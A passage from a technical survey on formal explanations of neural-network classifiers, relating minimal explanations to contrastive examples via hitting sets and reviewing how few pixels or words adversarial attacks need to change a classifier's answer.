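# Small contrastive examples in deep networks and the reliability of approximate explanations

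## Explanations, contrastive examples and how they are linked

A deep neural network is a program that passes an input through many layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers learned from training examples. Many such networks are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "ship" for a photograph and "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Inspecting the learned numbers does not reveal why the network classified a particular photograph as "cat". Formal explainability is a branch of computer science that seeks explanations which can be proved correct. Such an explanation is usually a set of input features, say forty pixels, chosen so that as long as they keep their values, no change to the rest of the image can change the class.

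Small sets of this kind are easier to read than large ones, but the smallest is very hard to find. As a compromise, Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, proposed finding a reasonably small set and proving that the smallest one cannot be smaller by more than a certain factor. The proof uses a second kind of set, made up of features that can change the network's answer when they are altered. Bassan and Katz tested the idea on tiny networks, with 784 inputs and 40 hidden units, but they also gave a reason to think it would carry over to big ones. Other researchers had changed the answers of much larger networks by altering one pixel of a photograph or a few words of a text. The existence of such small sets, Bassan and Katz wrote, "suggests that useful approximations exist in large DNNs" (deep neural networks).

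A successful attack shows what can change a classification, whereas an explanation identifies what is guaranteed to preserve it. Getting from an attack to an explanation requires a few definitions and one theorem.

### The two kinds of set

A classifier N has features numbered from 1 to m. A feature is a part of the input that can change independently of the others, such as a pixel or a word. The input to be explained is v, and the classifier's answer for it is c, so N(v) = c. Each feature has an allowed range, which is the set of values it may take when altered and always includes its value in v. R is the set of all inputs whose features stay within their ranges.

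An explanation is a set E of features such that

∀x ∈ R: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in E) → N(x) = c

In words, every allowed input that agrees with v on the features in E gets the answer c. The literature also calls such a set an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason. The set of all features is always an explanation, but not a useful one. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature leaves a set that is no longer an explanation. It is minimum if no explanation has fewer features.

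Bassan and Katz illustrate the gap between minimal and minimum with a toy network of three inputs, each of which can be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), features 1 and 2 together form a minimal explanation, since neither is enough alone, but the minimum explanation is feature 3 by itself. A search that removes features one at a time and starts with feature 3 stops at features 1 and 2 because it can remove neither, even though that set is twice as large as necessary.

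A contrastive example is a set C of features such that

∃x ∈ R: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in C) and N(x) ≠ c

A set of features C is a contrastive example if altering only those features, within the allowed range, can change the network's answer. A single pixel qualifies even if only one of its sixteen million possible shades changes the answer. A contrastive example with one feature is a contrastive singleton. A contrastive pair has two features, neither of which is a contrastive singleton. More generally, a contrastive example is minimal if it contains no smaller one.

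An adversarial example is an altered input, usually close to the original, that gets a different answer from the network. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that the features on which the two inputs differ form a contrastive example. An attack that succeeds by altering one pixel has therefore found a contrastive singleton. The set need not be minimal, since an attack that altered five pixels may have needed only two of them.

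Adding features to an explanation leaves it an explanation, because fixing more features only narrows the set of inputs that must get the same prediction. The same is true of a contrastive example, because the added features can keep their original values.

### What a verifier decides

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, and either finds an input that meets both conditions or proves that none exists. To test whether E is an explanation, one fixes the features in E at their values in v, lets the others vary over their ranges, and has the verifier search for an input on which the network's output is not c. E is an explanation if the verifier proves that no such input exists. To test whether C is a contrastive example, one instead fixes the features outside C, lets those in C vary, and runs the same search. C is contrastive if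 the verifier finds such an input.

This is one question, asked about complementary sets. E is an explanation exactly when the features outside E do not form a contrastive example.

The two outcomes require different evidence, though. Anyone can confirm that an input changes the answer by running the network on it. Only a proof can show that no such input exists, because the claim covers every point in a vast space. A researcher can therefore find contrastive examples in a very large network by trial and error, without a verifier, but cannot establish an explanation that way, however many attacks fail. This is why Bassan and Katz could point to evidence from large networks that no verifier of the time could handle.

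Answering one verifier query is an NP-complete problem for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Confirming that an explanation is minimal takes one more query for each feature in it, to check whether the answer can change once that feature is free. Confirming that it is minimum requires ruling out every smaller set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that earlier work by Barceló and colleagues placed the search for the smallest explanation of a neural network's answer one level above NP in the standard ranking of difficulty.

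The 2026 paper also considers explanations that need to hold only with a certain probability. It shows that, for a single prediction, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find such an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest size. The 2022 claim is therefore better read as a description of what tends to happen than as a guarantee for all networks and inputs. On real networks, small contrastive examples may be plentiful enough to give a good bound.

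### Why every explanation meets every contrastive example

The method of Bassan and Katz relies on two facts: every explanation contains every contrastive singleton and at least one member of every contrastive pair. The same argument proves both facts and extends to larger contrastive sets.

Every explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive example. To see why, let C be a contrastive example and E a set of features that shares none with C. Some allowed input x matches v everywhere outside C, including on all of E, but gets a different answer. Fixing the features in E at their values in v therefore doesn't guarantee the answer, so E is not an explanation. If C has only one feature, every explanation must contain it.

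Conversely, any hitting set for all the contrastive examples is an explanation. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Let H be a hitting set for all the contrastive examples, and suppose H is not an explanation. Then some allowed input x matches v on H but gets a different answer. The features on which x differs from v form a contrastive example with no member in H, which contradicts the choice of H.

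The explanations are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive examples, so a minimum hitting set is a minimum explanation and a minimal hitting set is a minimal explanation. A set that hits every minimal contrastive example hits all of them, because each contrastive example contains a minimal one. Likewise, the minimal contrastive examples are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations.

Finding a minimum hitting set is itself NP-hard, but Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) note in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* that modern solvers can do it in practice, and that using contrastive examples often takes less computation than searching for a minimum explanation directly.

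For approximation, the list of contrastive examples can be incomplete. A set that hits all of them also hits any ten of them, so the size of the smallest set that hits those ten is a lower bound on the size of the minimum explanation. Adding a contrastive example can raise this bound but never lower it. The bounding algorithm of Bassan and Katz computes such a bound from singletons and pairs alone.

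Reiter (1987) proved the theorem for faulty devices in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, before the interest in explaining neural networks. One example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, the circuit returns 1 and 0, both wrong. A conflict set is a set of gates that cannot all be working, given the circuit's inputs and outputs. A diagnosis is a minimal set of gates whose failure would explain the output. The adder has two minimal conflict sets, {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}, and three diagnoses, {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. Each diagnosis hits both conflict sets, meaning that it contains at least one gate from each. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are always the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

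Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, applied the result to classifiers. The assumption "this feature keeps its value" replaces "this gate works", and the demand for a different answer replaces the faulty output. An explanation is a set of features that cannot all keep their values if the answer changes, and it corresponds to a conflict set. A minimal contrastive example is a minimal set of features that must be allowed to vary before the answer can change, and it corresponds to a diagnosis.

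Ignatiev and colleagues observe that, for classifiers, a single feature is a contrastive example exactly when it belongs to every minimal explanation. This result has a precedent in circuit diagnosis, where a single gate is a diagnosis exactly when it belongs to every conflict set.

They also illustrate this with a classifier made of decision trees, which they trained to tell genuine handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. They mapped every pixel that could change the classifier's answer on its own. For one genuine 6, these included pixels at the very edge of the picture, where a digit has no ink. The program that made the fakes occasionally left grey specks there, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. By the theorem, every explanation of that answer must include those edge pixels, even though they seem a strange reason to call a 6 genuine.

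### Five features worked through

A small example is a classifier with five features, each 0 or 1, and weights 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1. It adds up the weights of the features that equal 1 and answers "yes" when this score is at least 10. The input to explain has all five features at 1, so it scores 14 and the answer is "yes", with 4 points to spare.

Altering a feature means setting it to 0, which lowers the score by the feature's weight. A set is therefore contrastive exactly when its weights add up to more than 4. Feature 1 has weight 5, so {1} is contrastive, and no other single feature has enough weight. Among the pairs without feature 1, {2,3} has a total weight of 6, and {2,4} and {3,4} each have a total of 5. Pairing feature 5 with feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by at most 4, which leaves it at 10 or above, so these pairs are not contrastive. Any larger set without feature 1 contains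 one of the three contrastive pairs and so is not minimal. The minimal contrastive examples are {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}.

A hitting set must contain feature 1. It must also hit the three pairs, which form the sides of a triangle with corners 2, 3 and 4. A hitting set for a collection of pairs is called a vertex cover, because it is a choice of corners that touches every line. One corner of a triangle leaves the opposite side untouched, so a cover needs two. The minimal explanations are therefore {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}, and they are also minimum because each has three features. The definition confirms this, since the scores are 11, 10 and 10 when every feature outside the set drops to 0, and the answer stays "yes" each time. Finding only {1} and {2,3} is enough to show that every explanation has at least two features.

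Feature 5 is in none of the explanations and none of the minimal contrastive examples. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that a feature belongs to some minimal explanation if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive example. Suppose feature i belongs to a minimal explanation E. Releasing i while the rest of E stays fixed lets the answer change, so there is a contrastive example that shares only i with E. Any minimal contrastive example inside that one must still share a feature with E, and that feature can only be i. The other direction works the same way. Feature 5 has a positive weight but never changes the answer, because no combination of the other four features scores exactly 9.

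### One pixel or three numbers

These sizes depend on what counts as a feature. A greyscale pixel is one number, but a colour pixel is three, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore has 1,024 features if each pixel is a feature and 3,072 if each number is. An attack that succeeds by recolouring one pixel gives a contrastive singleton if pixels are the features. If the numbers are the features, it gives a contrastive example of up to three features, and the smallest contrastive example within it could have one, two or three.

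The five-feature example shows how this affects explanations. Suppose features 2, 3 and 4 are the colour values of one pixel, and we treat that pixel as a single feature P with weight 8, leaving features 1, P and 5. Altering P removes 8 points, so P is a contrastive singleton, where before there were only pairs. The minimum explanation is now {1, P}, which has two members instead of three but stands for four of the original features, one more than the guarantee needs.

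Bassan and Katz deliberately use such groups, which they call bundles, to make explanations easier to read. They prove that replacing each bundle in an explanation with its original features always gives a valid explanation, though it may no longer be minimal.

Grouping values into features never makes the smallest contrastive example larger. If altering three colour values changes the answer, then so does altering the pixels they belong to, and there are at most three such pixels. Reported contrastive examples may therefore be very small partly because the chosen features are coarse. The same applies to text, where a network turns each word into a long list of numbers and a "one-word" change alters the whole list.

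### How far a feature may move

The range of values each feature may take matters at least as much. If a pixel may take any value, an explanation's guarantee must hold for every way of filling in the pixels outside the explanation, including those that produce images resembling static. Bassan and colleagues report the common complaint that guarantees over whole domains produce explanations too large to be informative. One remedy is to restrict each feature to a small interval around its original value.

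There is also a practical reason to keep the range narrow: software for finding adversarial examples within a small distance has improved quickly, and it can then serve as the verifier. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this change made provable explanations possible for networks with a few hundred units, up from a few tens.

Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three real-valued features. The answer is 1 when x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). With no limit on the changes, changing any one feature can change the answer (x₂ = 4 is enough), so the only explanation is {1,2,3}. If the changes can add up to at most 1, then while x₁ stays at 1, x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3, and it would have to exceed 4 to change the answer. Features 2 and 3 are therefore no longer contrastive, and {1} is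 an explanation.

The five-feature example behaves the same way if each feature can take any value from 0 to 1. If the features can be lowered to 0, the contrastive sets are the ones above. If they can be lowered only to 0.5, altering a set removes only half its weight, so a contrastive example needs a total weight above 8. Feature 1 alone no longer qualifies, and neither does any pair.

| Lowest value allowed | Size of the smallest contrastive example | Size of the minimum explanation |
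|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, namely {1} | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3, such as {1,2,5} | 2, such as {1,5} |
| 0.75 | none exists | 0 |

In the last row, all five dials together can lower the score by at most 3.5 points, so the answer cannot change and even the empty set is an explanation.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that narrowing the range can only remove contrastive examples, because every input allowed in the narrow range is also allowed in the wide one. Narrowing can, however, make a remaining contrastive example minimal. The set {1,2,5} was already contrastive in the wide range, but it became minimal only when narrowing removed {1}. Feature 5 then appeared in an explanation for the first time.

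Huang and Marques-Silva also state that the number of minimal explanations never falls as the range widens. The dials example is a counterexample. With a floor of 0.5, a set is an explanation when its weights add up to at least 6. Seven minimal sets meet this condition: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {1,5}, {2,3}, {2,4,5} and {3,4,5}. With the full range, there are three minimal explanations.

The hitting-set theorem holds for any range, provided that the explanations and the contrastive examples use the same one. Mixing ranges can give wrong bounds. The full-range sets {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4} show that a full-range explanation needs at least three features, but when the dials stop at 0.5, {1,5} is an explanation with only two. A contrastive example from a small interval remains one over the full range, but the converse can fail, so an attack that lets its one pixel take any colour gives no lower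 bound on the size of explanations over a small interval.

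## How few pixels or words change a classifier's answer

Bassan and Katz cited two earlier works to support their remark about large networks. In one, researchers recoloured a single pixel of an image, and in the other they replaced or added words in short texts. Most of those results concern tiny images, short sentences and networks that were not the best available at the time. Stronger evidence about full-sized photographs came later, and it mostly involves changing tens of pixels, which is still a tiny share of a photograph.

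All these works report attacks, and each successful attack yields a contrastive example. The number of features it changes is an upper bound on the size of the smallest contrastive example for that input, because a better search might find one with fewer features. A failed search does not prove that no such example exists. The reported success rates are therefore lower bounds and the feature counts are upper bounds, and both have changed considerably as the searches improved.

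### One pixel in 2017

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tried to change a network's answer by changing the colour of one pixel. Even an image of 32 by 32 pixels allows about 17 billion such changes, since each of the 1,024 pixels can take any of nearly 17 million colours. They therefore used differential evolution, a method that improves a pool of guesses by recombining them. The program starts with 400 guesses, each made up of two numbers for the pixel's position and three for its colour, and scores them by the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. In every round it combines existing guesses into 400 new ones, and a new guess replaces an old one if it scores better. The search stops after at most 100 rounds. It took between 12,400 and 25,600 runs of the network on average to change an answer, and it needed only the network's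 output.

The small images came from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". Su and colleagues attacked three networks by altering one pixel per image, and changed the answer for 63.5%, 68.7% and 72.9% of the images. These are the highest one-pixel rates in the paper, and they come from a version of the test set published by the competition website Kaggle, which has 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or sprinkled with stray pixels. The researchers used 500 images for each network, including some it already misclassified, and took the network's original answer as the label.

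That choice of label is not a problem for explanations, because a contrastive example changes the network's answer whether or not that answer was right. The rates are less informative, however, because damaged and misclassified images are probably easy targets. When a network scores two classes almost equally, a small change to the image is enough to switch its answer.

Su and colleagues then repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 test images, using only images that the networks had classified correctly. The success rate fell from 68.7% to 22.6% for the all-convolutional network, and the rates for the other two networks fell to 31.4% and 35.2%. Several things had changed at once, including small details of the networks, so the fall has no single cause. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the cleaner images may explain it. The lower rates are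 the better guide to how often an ordinary small image has a contrastive singleton.

Allowing more pixels helped. On the Kaggle images, the success rate against the all-convolutional network rose from 68.7% with one pixel to 86.5% with three. The rate for five pixels was 86.3%, which is slightly lower. A real decline is impossible on the same network and images, because adding features to a contrastive example leaves it a contrastive example. Either the search missed some images with five pixels that it would have caught with three, or the networks differed. (The text of the paper names the all-convolutional network for both tests, but a table caption names a different network for the five-pixel test.)

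The pixel changes were large, with an average shift in each colour value of between 123 and 158 on a scale from 0 to 255. These singletons were found using the widest allowed range, and the experiment does not show that they would also exist in a narrow one.

Su and colleagues also tested larger inputs from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They resized 150 photographs to 227 by 227 pixels (51,529 pixels each) and attacked AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified 57% of ImageNet test images correctly. Changing one pixel changed the answer for 16.04% of the photographs, or about 24. The search used the same number of guesses as before although there were 50 times as many positions to try, so a longer search might have succeeded on more photographs. The network's average confidence in the wrong answer was only 22.9%. That is enough for a contrastive example, because the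 new class only has to come first, but it suggests that the network was often unsure.

Bassan and Katz cited this work as evidence about large, state-of-the-art networks, but the CIFAR-10 results do not fit that description. The inputs had 1,024 pixels, and the three networks scored between 85% and 88% on the Kaggle images. The only one-pixel evidence on large inputs comes from two dozen photographs and AlexNet, which by 2017 was well behind the leading networks. Several of those classified more than 77% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

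Later work on single pixels did little to fill the gap. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 32 studies published since 2017 and criticised the field for overusing toy benchmarks. They also observed that single pixels matter more in low-resolution images and shallow networks, where each pixel carries more of the picture's meaning. If so, success on small images is a poor predictor of success on large ones.

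### A few words in 2020

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) describes a program that alters text to change a classifier's answer. The program uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks in sentences. It first ranks the words of a text by how much the classifier's confidence drops when each is deleted. It then blanks out the most important word and uses BERT to generate up to 50 replacements. A filter discards replacements that are a different part of speech or that, according to a second program, change the sentence's meaning too much. If none of the rest changes the answer, the program keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. It can also insert a word by placing a blank beside an existing word and filling it with BERT.

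The attacks targeted three kinds of classifier, the strongest of which was BERT, fine-tuned for each task. Its accuracy on Amazon product reviews was initially 96%. Replacements alone reduced this to 36%, insertions alone to 20%, and choosing freely between the two at each word to 11%. Across seven text datasets, replacements alone lowered BERT's accuracy by 20 to 64 percentage points. Three of the datasets, including the Amazon reviews, had only 100 test sentences each.

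These falls in accuracy don't show how many words had to change, because the program could continue until it had tried every word. Garg and Ramakrishnan plotted the effect against the share of words changed for TREC, a collection of short questions. The classifiers were fairly robust when the program could change at most 20% of the words, and the effect levelled off at 40% to 50%. The questions average 7.6 words, so half of one is only three or four words, but that is a far larger share of the input than one pixel, which is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image.

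Other texts in the study were also short, with average lengths ranging from 3.2 words in a collection of opinion phrases to 23.5 words in a collection of objective and subjective sentences. If the features are words, these are among the smallest inputs in the literature on contrastive examples, regardless of the network's size. An explanation for a ten-word sentence can then contain at most ten words, which leaves little room for a good approximation to improve on a bad one. If the features are instead the numbers BERT uses to represent the words, a ten-word sentence has 7,680 features, but changing one word alters 768 of them.

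Insertions raise a more basic difficulty because a contrastive example changes the values of a fixed list of features, and an inserted word is not a new value for any of them. If the sentence "the soup was cold" has one feature for each word position, inserting the single word "tomato" before "soup" changes the second, third and fourth features and moves "cold" to a fifth position that the original did not have.

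One could fix this by treating each gap between words as a feature whose original value is "empty", so that an insertion alters one feature. But a four-word sentence would then have nine features instead of four, and its explanations could include requirements such as "no word between the second and third". Bassan and Katz's argument requires a single list of features for both kinds of set, so without such a fix only the replacement results count as evidence for it.

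In the three collections for which Garg and Ramakrishnan separated the effects, between 14% and 24% of test sentences changed class when the program could both replace and insert words, but not when it could only replace them. For the Amazon reviews, the relevant figure is the fall to 36%, not the fall to 11%.

The allowed range matters for words as much as for colours. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT might replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good", which is why they needed a filter. That change is useless to an attacker, because a sentiment classifier should respond to it. But "good" is still a valid contrastive singleton under the definition if its allowed range includes every word in the vocabulary. Small contrastive examples in text therefore need not indicate a flaw in the network. Those found when the range is limited to close synonyms do suggest a flaw, but they are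 harder to find.

The filter was imperfect. Human readers identified the intended sentiment of 90% to 96% of the original sentences, but only 84% to 85% after replacements. Some of the classifier's changed answers were therefore reasonable, because the meaning had changed.

BERT was also harder to mislead than the two simpler classifiers. On the Amazon reviews, its accuracy after word replacements was 36%, compared with 21% and 16% for the others. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's size and its prior training on a lot of text may explain the difference. All three classifiers are much smaller than the language models of 2026, so the comparison can't establish how many words must be replaced to change those models' classifications. But it is a reason not to assume that the number shrinks as networks grow.

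### The search for the fewest pixels

After 2017, several groups looked for the fewest pixels that would change a classifier's answer, instead of fixing the number in advance. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) relies on the boundary between two classes being nearly flat close to a typical image. The program estimates this flat surface, finds the input numbers that move the image towards it fastest, and changes those first. It changed the answer on all 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four networks with accuracies between 72% and 78%. The median share of pixels changed was between 0.14% and 0.29%. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, 0.2% is about 100 pixels.

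Success depended on choosing the right pixels. When Modas and colleagues set the same number of randomly chosen values to random extremes, the answer changed for only 10% to 18% of the photographs. Altered photographs that had misled one network misled another only 8% to 28% of the time. Changing the same pixels to different colours might have misled the other network more often, but a successful attack on one network does not by itself provide a contrastive example for another.

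The same paper has some of the best evidence for very small sets, in a comparison Modas and colleagues included mainly to test speed. They ran the one-pixel search of Su and colleagues on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and whenever it failed they raised the number of pixels until it succeeded. The median was about one and a half pixels (0.15% of the image) for one network and about two (0.2%) for the other. Both networks were almost 93% accurate, more than the networks in the 2017 study. So at least half the images had a contrastive example of no more than two pixels.

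The result was very different on handwritten digits, whose images have 784 pixels, the same number of inputs as the networks that Bassan and Katz tested. The one-pixel search, extended in the same way, needed a median of 9.4% of the pixels (about 74), and SparseFool needed 1.7% (about 13). On CIFAR-10, SparseFool did worse, needing 11 to 13 pixels while the one-pixel search needed about two. Neither program finds the true minimum, and which one comes closer depends on the images.

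In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) replaced the evolving pool with a random search that changes a few pixels at a time. The search uses only the network's output, but they found that it beat even attacks with full access to the network's inner workings. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) instead used the gradient, which shows how the network's output responds to a tiny change in each input number. A count of changed numbers has no useful gradient, because it jumps from one whole number to the next. They replaced the count with a smooth approximation and had the program reset the smallest changes to zero as it ran.

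The measured size of a smallest contrastive example can depend heavily on the search program. Five programs attacked one of the ImageNet networks, a transformer (a type of network first developed for text) trained to resist attacks, using the same photographs. The median numbers of values they changed were 572, 66, 58, 31 and 23. Someone who had only the first program would have put the size of a typical smallest contrastive example about 25 times too high, and possibly more, because 23 is only an upper limit.

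For a ResNet-18, an ordinary ImageNet network, the median number of changes was 5. Cinà and colleagues count each colour value separately, so this means 5 of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, in at most five pixels. The median is this low partly because they include photographs that the network already misclassified and record zero changes for them. If a network misclassifies 40% of the photographs, for example, the zeros fill most of the lower half of the list, and only about one in six of the correctly classified photographs lies below the median.

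This may explain why, in the same table, a network trained to resist attacks had a median of 3, lower than the ordinary network's 5, when it should have been harder to change. Such training tends to reduce accuracy, and each additional mistake adds a zero. The zeros are not evidence of contrastive examples, because in those cases nothing was altered and the network's answer stayed the same.

### Photographs in 2025 and 2026

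In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images that the networks had classified correctly, and they counted whole pixels. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their program changed every answer of a ResNet152, a convolutional network with 82.7% accuracy, by altering 98 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it needed to alter 6 pixels for a simple network with 79.5% accuracy.

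Their other ImageNet network was a vision transformer, ViT-S/16, which cuts a photograph into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Its accuracy was 79.7%. The new program needed 211 pixels on this network. Two older programs in the paper's table needed fewer, 170 and 142, although Heshmati and colleagues write that the new program consistently changed the fewest pixels. The program that needed 142 failed on 0.1% of the photographs. All three figures are higher than the 98 pixels for the convolutional network.

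*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) has the most thorough measurements so far. It limits how many pixels can be changed and reports how many images the network still classifies correctly. Its new search uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to change, but keeps a change only if it brings the network closer to a different answer. The paper compares this search with a combination of three existing attacks, including Sparse-RS. The figures below count an image as changed if any of the four attacks succeeded, since one success proves that a contrastive example exists.

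An ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 19% of the images correctly when the attacks could alter three pixels, 5% when they could alter five, and 0.1% when they could alter ten. Nearly every image that the network classified correctly before the attacks therefore had a contrastive example of at most ten pixels, about 1% of the input.

When up to 20 pixels (0.04% of the photograph) could be changed, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 15% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly. This fell to 2% with 50 pixels and 0.3% with 100. As in the work of Cinà and colleagues, photographs that the network misclassified before any pixels were changed count as errors. If it started with about three quarters of the 1,000 photographs right, which is usual for this kind of network, then changing up to 20 pixels was enough to make it wrong on about four in five of those.

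Heshmati and colleagues needed 98 pixels, but they used different networks, and their program had to change the answer for every photograph, including the most difficult ones. A fixed limit of 20 pixels leaves those out. The 2026 search is probably also better at finding small sets.

Unlike the 2017 paper, these results show that altering a tiny fraction of the pixels in a large photograph is usually enough to change the answer of a reasonably accurate network. The sets of altered pixels are a smaller share of the image on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but they appear to contain more pixels, since altering up to 20 pixels succeeds less often on ImageNet than altering up to five does on CIFAR-10.

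### Networks trained to resist

Training a network on altered images labeled with their correct classes can make it harder to attack. The usual method alters every pixel very slightly, and it only partly protects against large changes to a few pixels. Modas and colleagues found that, with such training, the median share of pixels altered to change a CIFAR-10 network's answer rose from 1.3% to 2.4%, or from about 13 pixels to 25.

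The 2026 paper covers nine CIFAR-10 networks with training of this general kind. When up to 20 pixels could be changed, the networks still classified between 3% and 11% of the images correctly. For two of the networks, the paper also gives results at other limits: 42% and 58% of the images stayed correct with five pixels, 21% and 29% with ten, and 0.3% and 0% with thirty. For the ordinary network, only 5% stayed correct with five pixels, so the training perhaps tripled or quadrupled the number of pixels needed to change an answer, but it did not make small contrastive examples rare.

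Training against changes to a few pixels works better. The paper includes two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, which still classified 32% and 56% of the images correctly after attacks on up to 20 pixels. Some of the attacks made these networks look far more robust than they were. Two programs that always follow the gradient left at least 75% of the images correctly classified on both networks, while Sparse-RS, which ignores the gradient, left 35% and 61%. The training had made the gradient misleading without removing all the contrastive examples. The figures of 32% and 56% may also overstate the networks' robustness, since longer runs of the new search found more successful attacks.

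On ImageNet, transformers seem to withstand these attacks better than convolutional networks. The 2026 paper tested three convolutional networks and one transformer, all trained to resist slight changes to every pixel. When the attack could change up to 50 pixels, the convolutional networks still classified 3% to 6% of the photographs correctly, and the transformer 23%. At 100 pixels, the transformer still classified 12% correctly. Cinà and colleagues report a similar difference, with a median of 23 changed values for their transformer and medians of 3, 5 and 13 for the three other ImageNet networks in the same table.

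With the figures for ViT-S/16, this makes three comparisons in which a transformer needed more changes than the convolutional networks compared with it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the networks also differ in size, training and starting accuracy, and two of the three comparisons use transformers from the same research group. Morshed and colleagues list the weaknesses of transformers among the topics that still need study.

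### A narrower range needs more pixels

In all the counts so far, a pixel could take any colour. Heshmati and colleagues reran their program with an added penalty on large changes. The biggest change to any colour value then averaged about 2% of the full scale on ImageNet and 3% on CIFAR-10. The number of changed pixels rose from 98 to 739 for the ResNet152, from 211 to 459 for the vision transformer, and from 6 to 48 for the CIFAR-10 network.

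Modas and colleagues used a looser restriction and found a milder effect. On 100 ImageNet photographs, SparseFool had to change more pixels when each value could move only slightly, but raising the limit beyond about 25 on the 255 scale hardly changed the number. This suggests that many contrastive examples do not depend on garish colours. But SparseFool is not designed to exploit the most extreme values, so a different program might have found smaller sets of pixels when allowed the full range.

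Very small contrastive examples are hardest to find in the setting where formal explanations are most practical to prove. Izza and colleagues could prove explanations for larger networks because they restricted each feature to a small interval. With features restricted this way, the smallest contrastive examples found so far contain dozens or hundreds of pixels.

### The results side by side

The table treats ImageNet photographs as 224 by 224 pixels, except for AlexNet. Where the last column reads "all", the success rate includes images the network misclassified before they were altered. The *BAE* row uses replacements only and gives the share of correctly classified texts whose class changed, calculated from accuracy before and after the attack.

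| Source | Classifier and data | Input size | Features changed | Success rate | Inputs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Three networks, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 1 pixel | 63.5–72.9% | All, compared with the network's own answer |
| Su and colleagues | Three networks, original CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 1 pixel | 22.6–35.2% | Correctly classified |
| Su and colleagues | AlexNet, ImageNet | 51,529 pixels | 1 pixel | 16.04% | 150 random photographs |
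| Garg and Ramakrishnan | BERT, seven text collections | 3–23 words on average | No limit | 20–67% | Correctly classified |
| Modas and colleagues | Two networks, CIFAR-10, extended one-pixel search | 1,024 pixels | Median 1.5–2 pixels | 100% | 100 images |
| Modas and colleagues | Four networks, ImageNet | 50,176 pixels | Median 0.14–0.29% of pixels | 100% | 4,000 photographs |
| Cinà and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 150,528 numbers | Median 5 numbers | 100% | All |
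| Heshmati and colleagues | ResNet152, ImageNet | 50,176 pixels | 98 pixels | 100% | Correctly classified |
| Heshmati and colleagues | ViT-S/16, ImageNet | 50,176 pixels | 142–211 pixels, by method | 99.9–100% | Correctly classified |
| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | Up to 3, 5 or 10 pixels | 81%, 95%, 99.9% | All |
| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Two networks trained against few-pixel changes, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | Up to 20 pixels | 44% and 68% | All |
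| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50,176 pixels | Up to 20, 50 or 100 pixels | 85%, 98%, 99.7% | All |
| *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | Transformer trained to resist attacks, ImageNet | 50,176 pixels | Up to 20, 50 or 100 pixels | 57%, 77%, 88% | All |

The bounding algorithm of Bassan and Katz works with singletons and pairs, so the most relevant rows are those with one or two pixels. There is good evidence that small colour photographs can have contrastive examples of this size. A simple search found a singleton in about a quarter to a third of correctly classified images, and for two fairly accurate networks, changing one or two pixels was enough to change the classifier's answer on at least half of the images.

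For large photographs, the only direct test of single pixels is the one on AlexNet. The lowest limit in the 2026 paper's ImageNet tests was 20 pixels, so an attack could change 20 even where two would have been enough. Some of those photographs may well have contrastive pairs. The ResNet-18's median of five changed values makes this plausible, although the zeros included in that median lower it. But an algorithm that accepts only singletons and pairs can't use a contrastive example of 20 pixels, even though 20 is a tiny fraction of the image's 50,176.

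## How many small contrastive examples an input has

An attack stops at its first success, so it shows that an image has at least one small contrastive example, but not how many. The number matters because every explanation must contain every contrastive singleton, a single pixel that can change the answer on its own. An image with 47 singletons therefore has no explanation smaller than 47 pixels. Counting the singletons requires testing every pixel, and showing that there are none requires proving that no change to any single pixel changes the answer. Researchers have done both for images of up to 32 by 32 pixels.

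### Testing every pixel of ten digits

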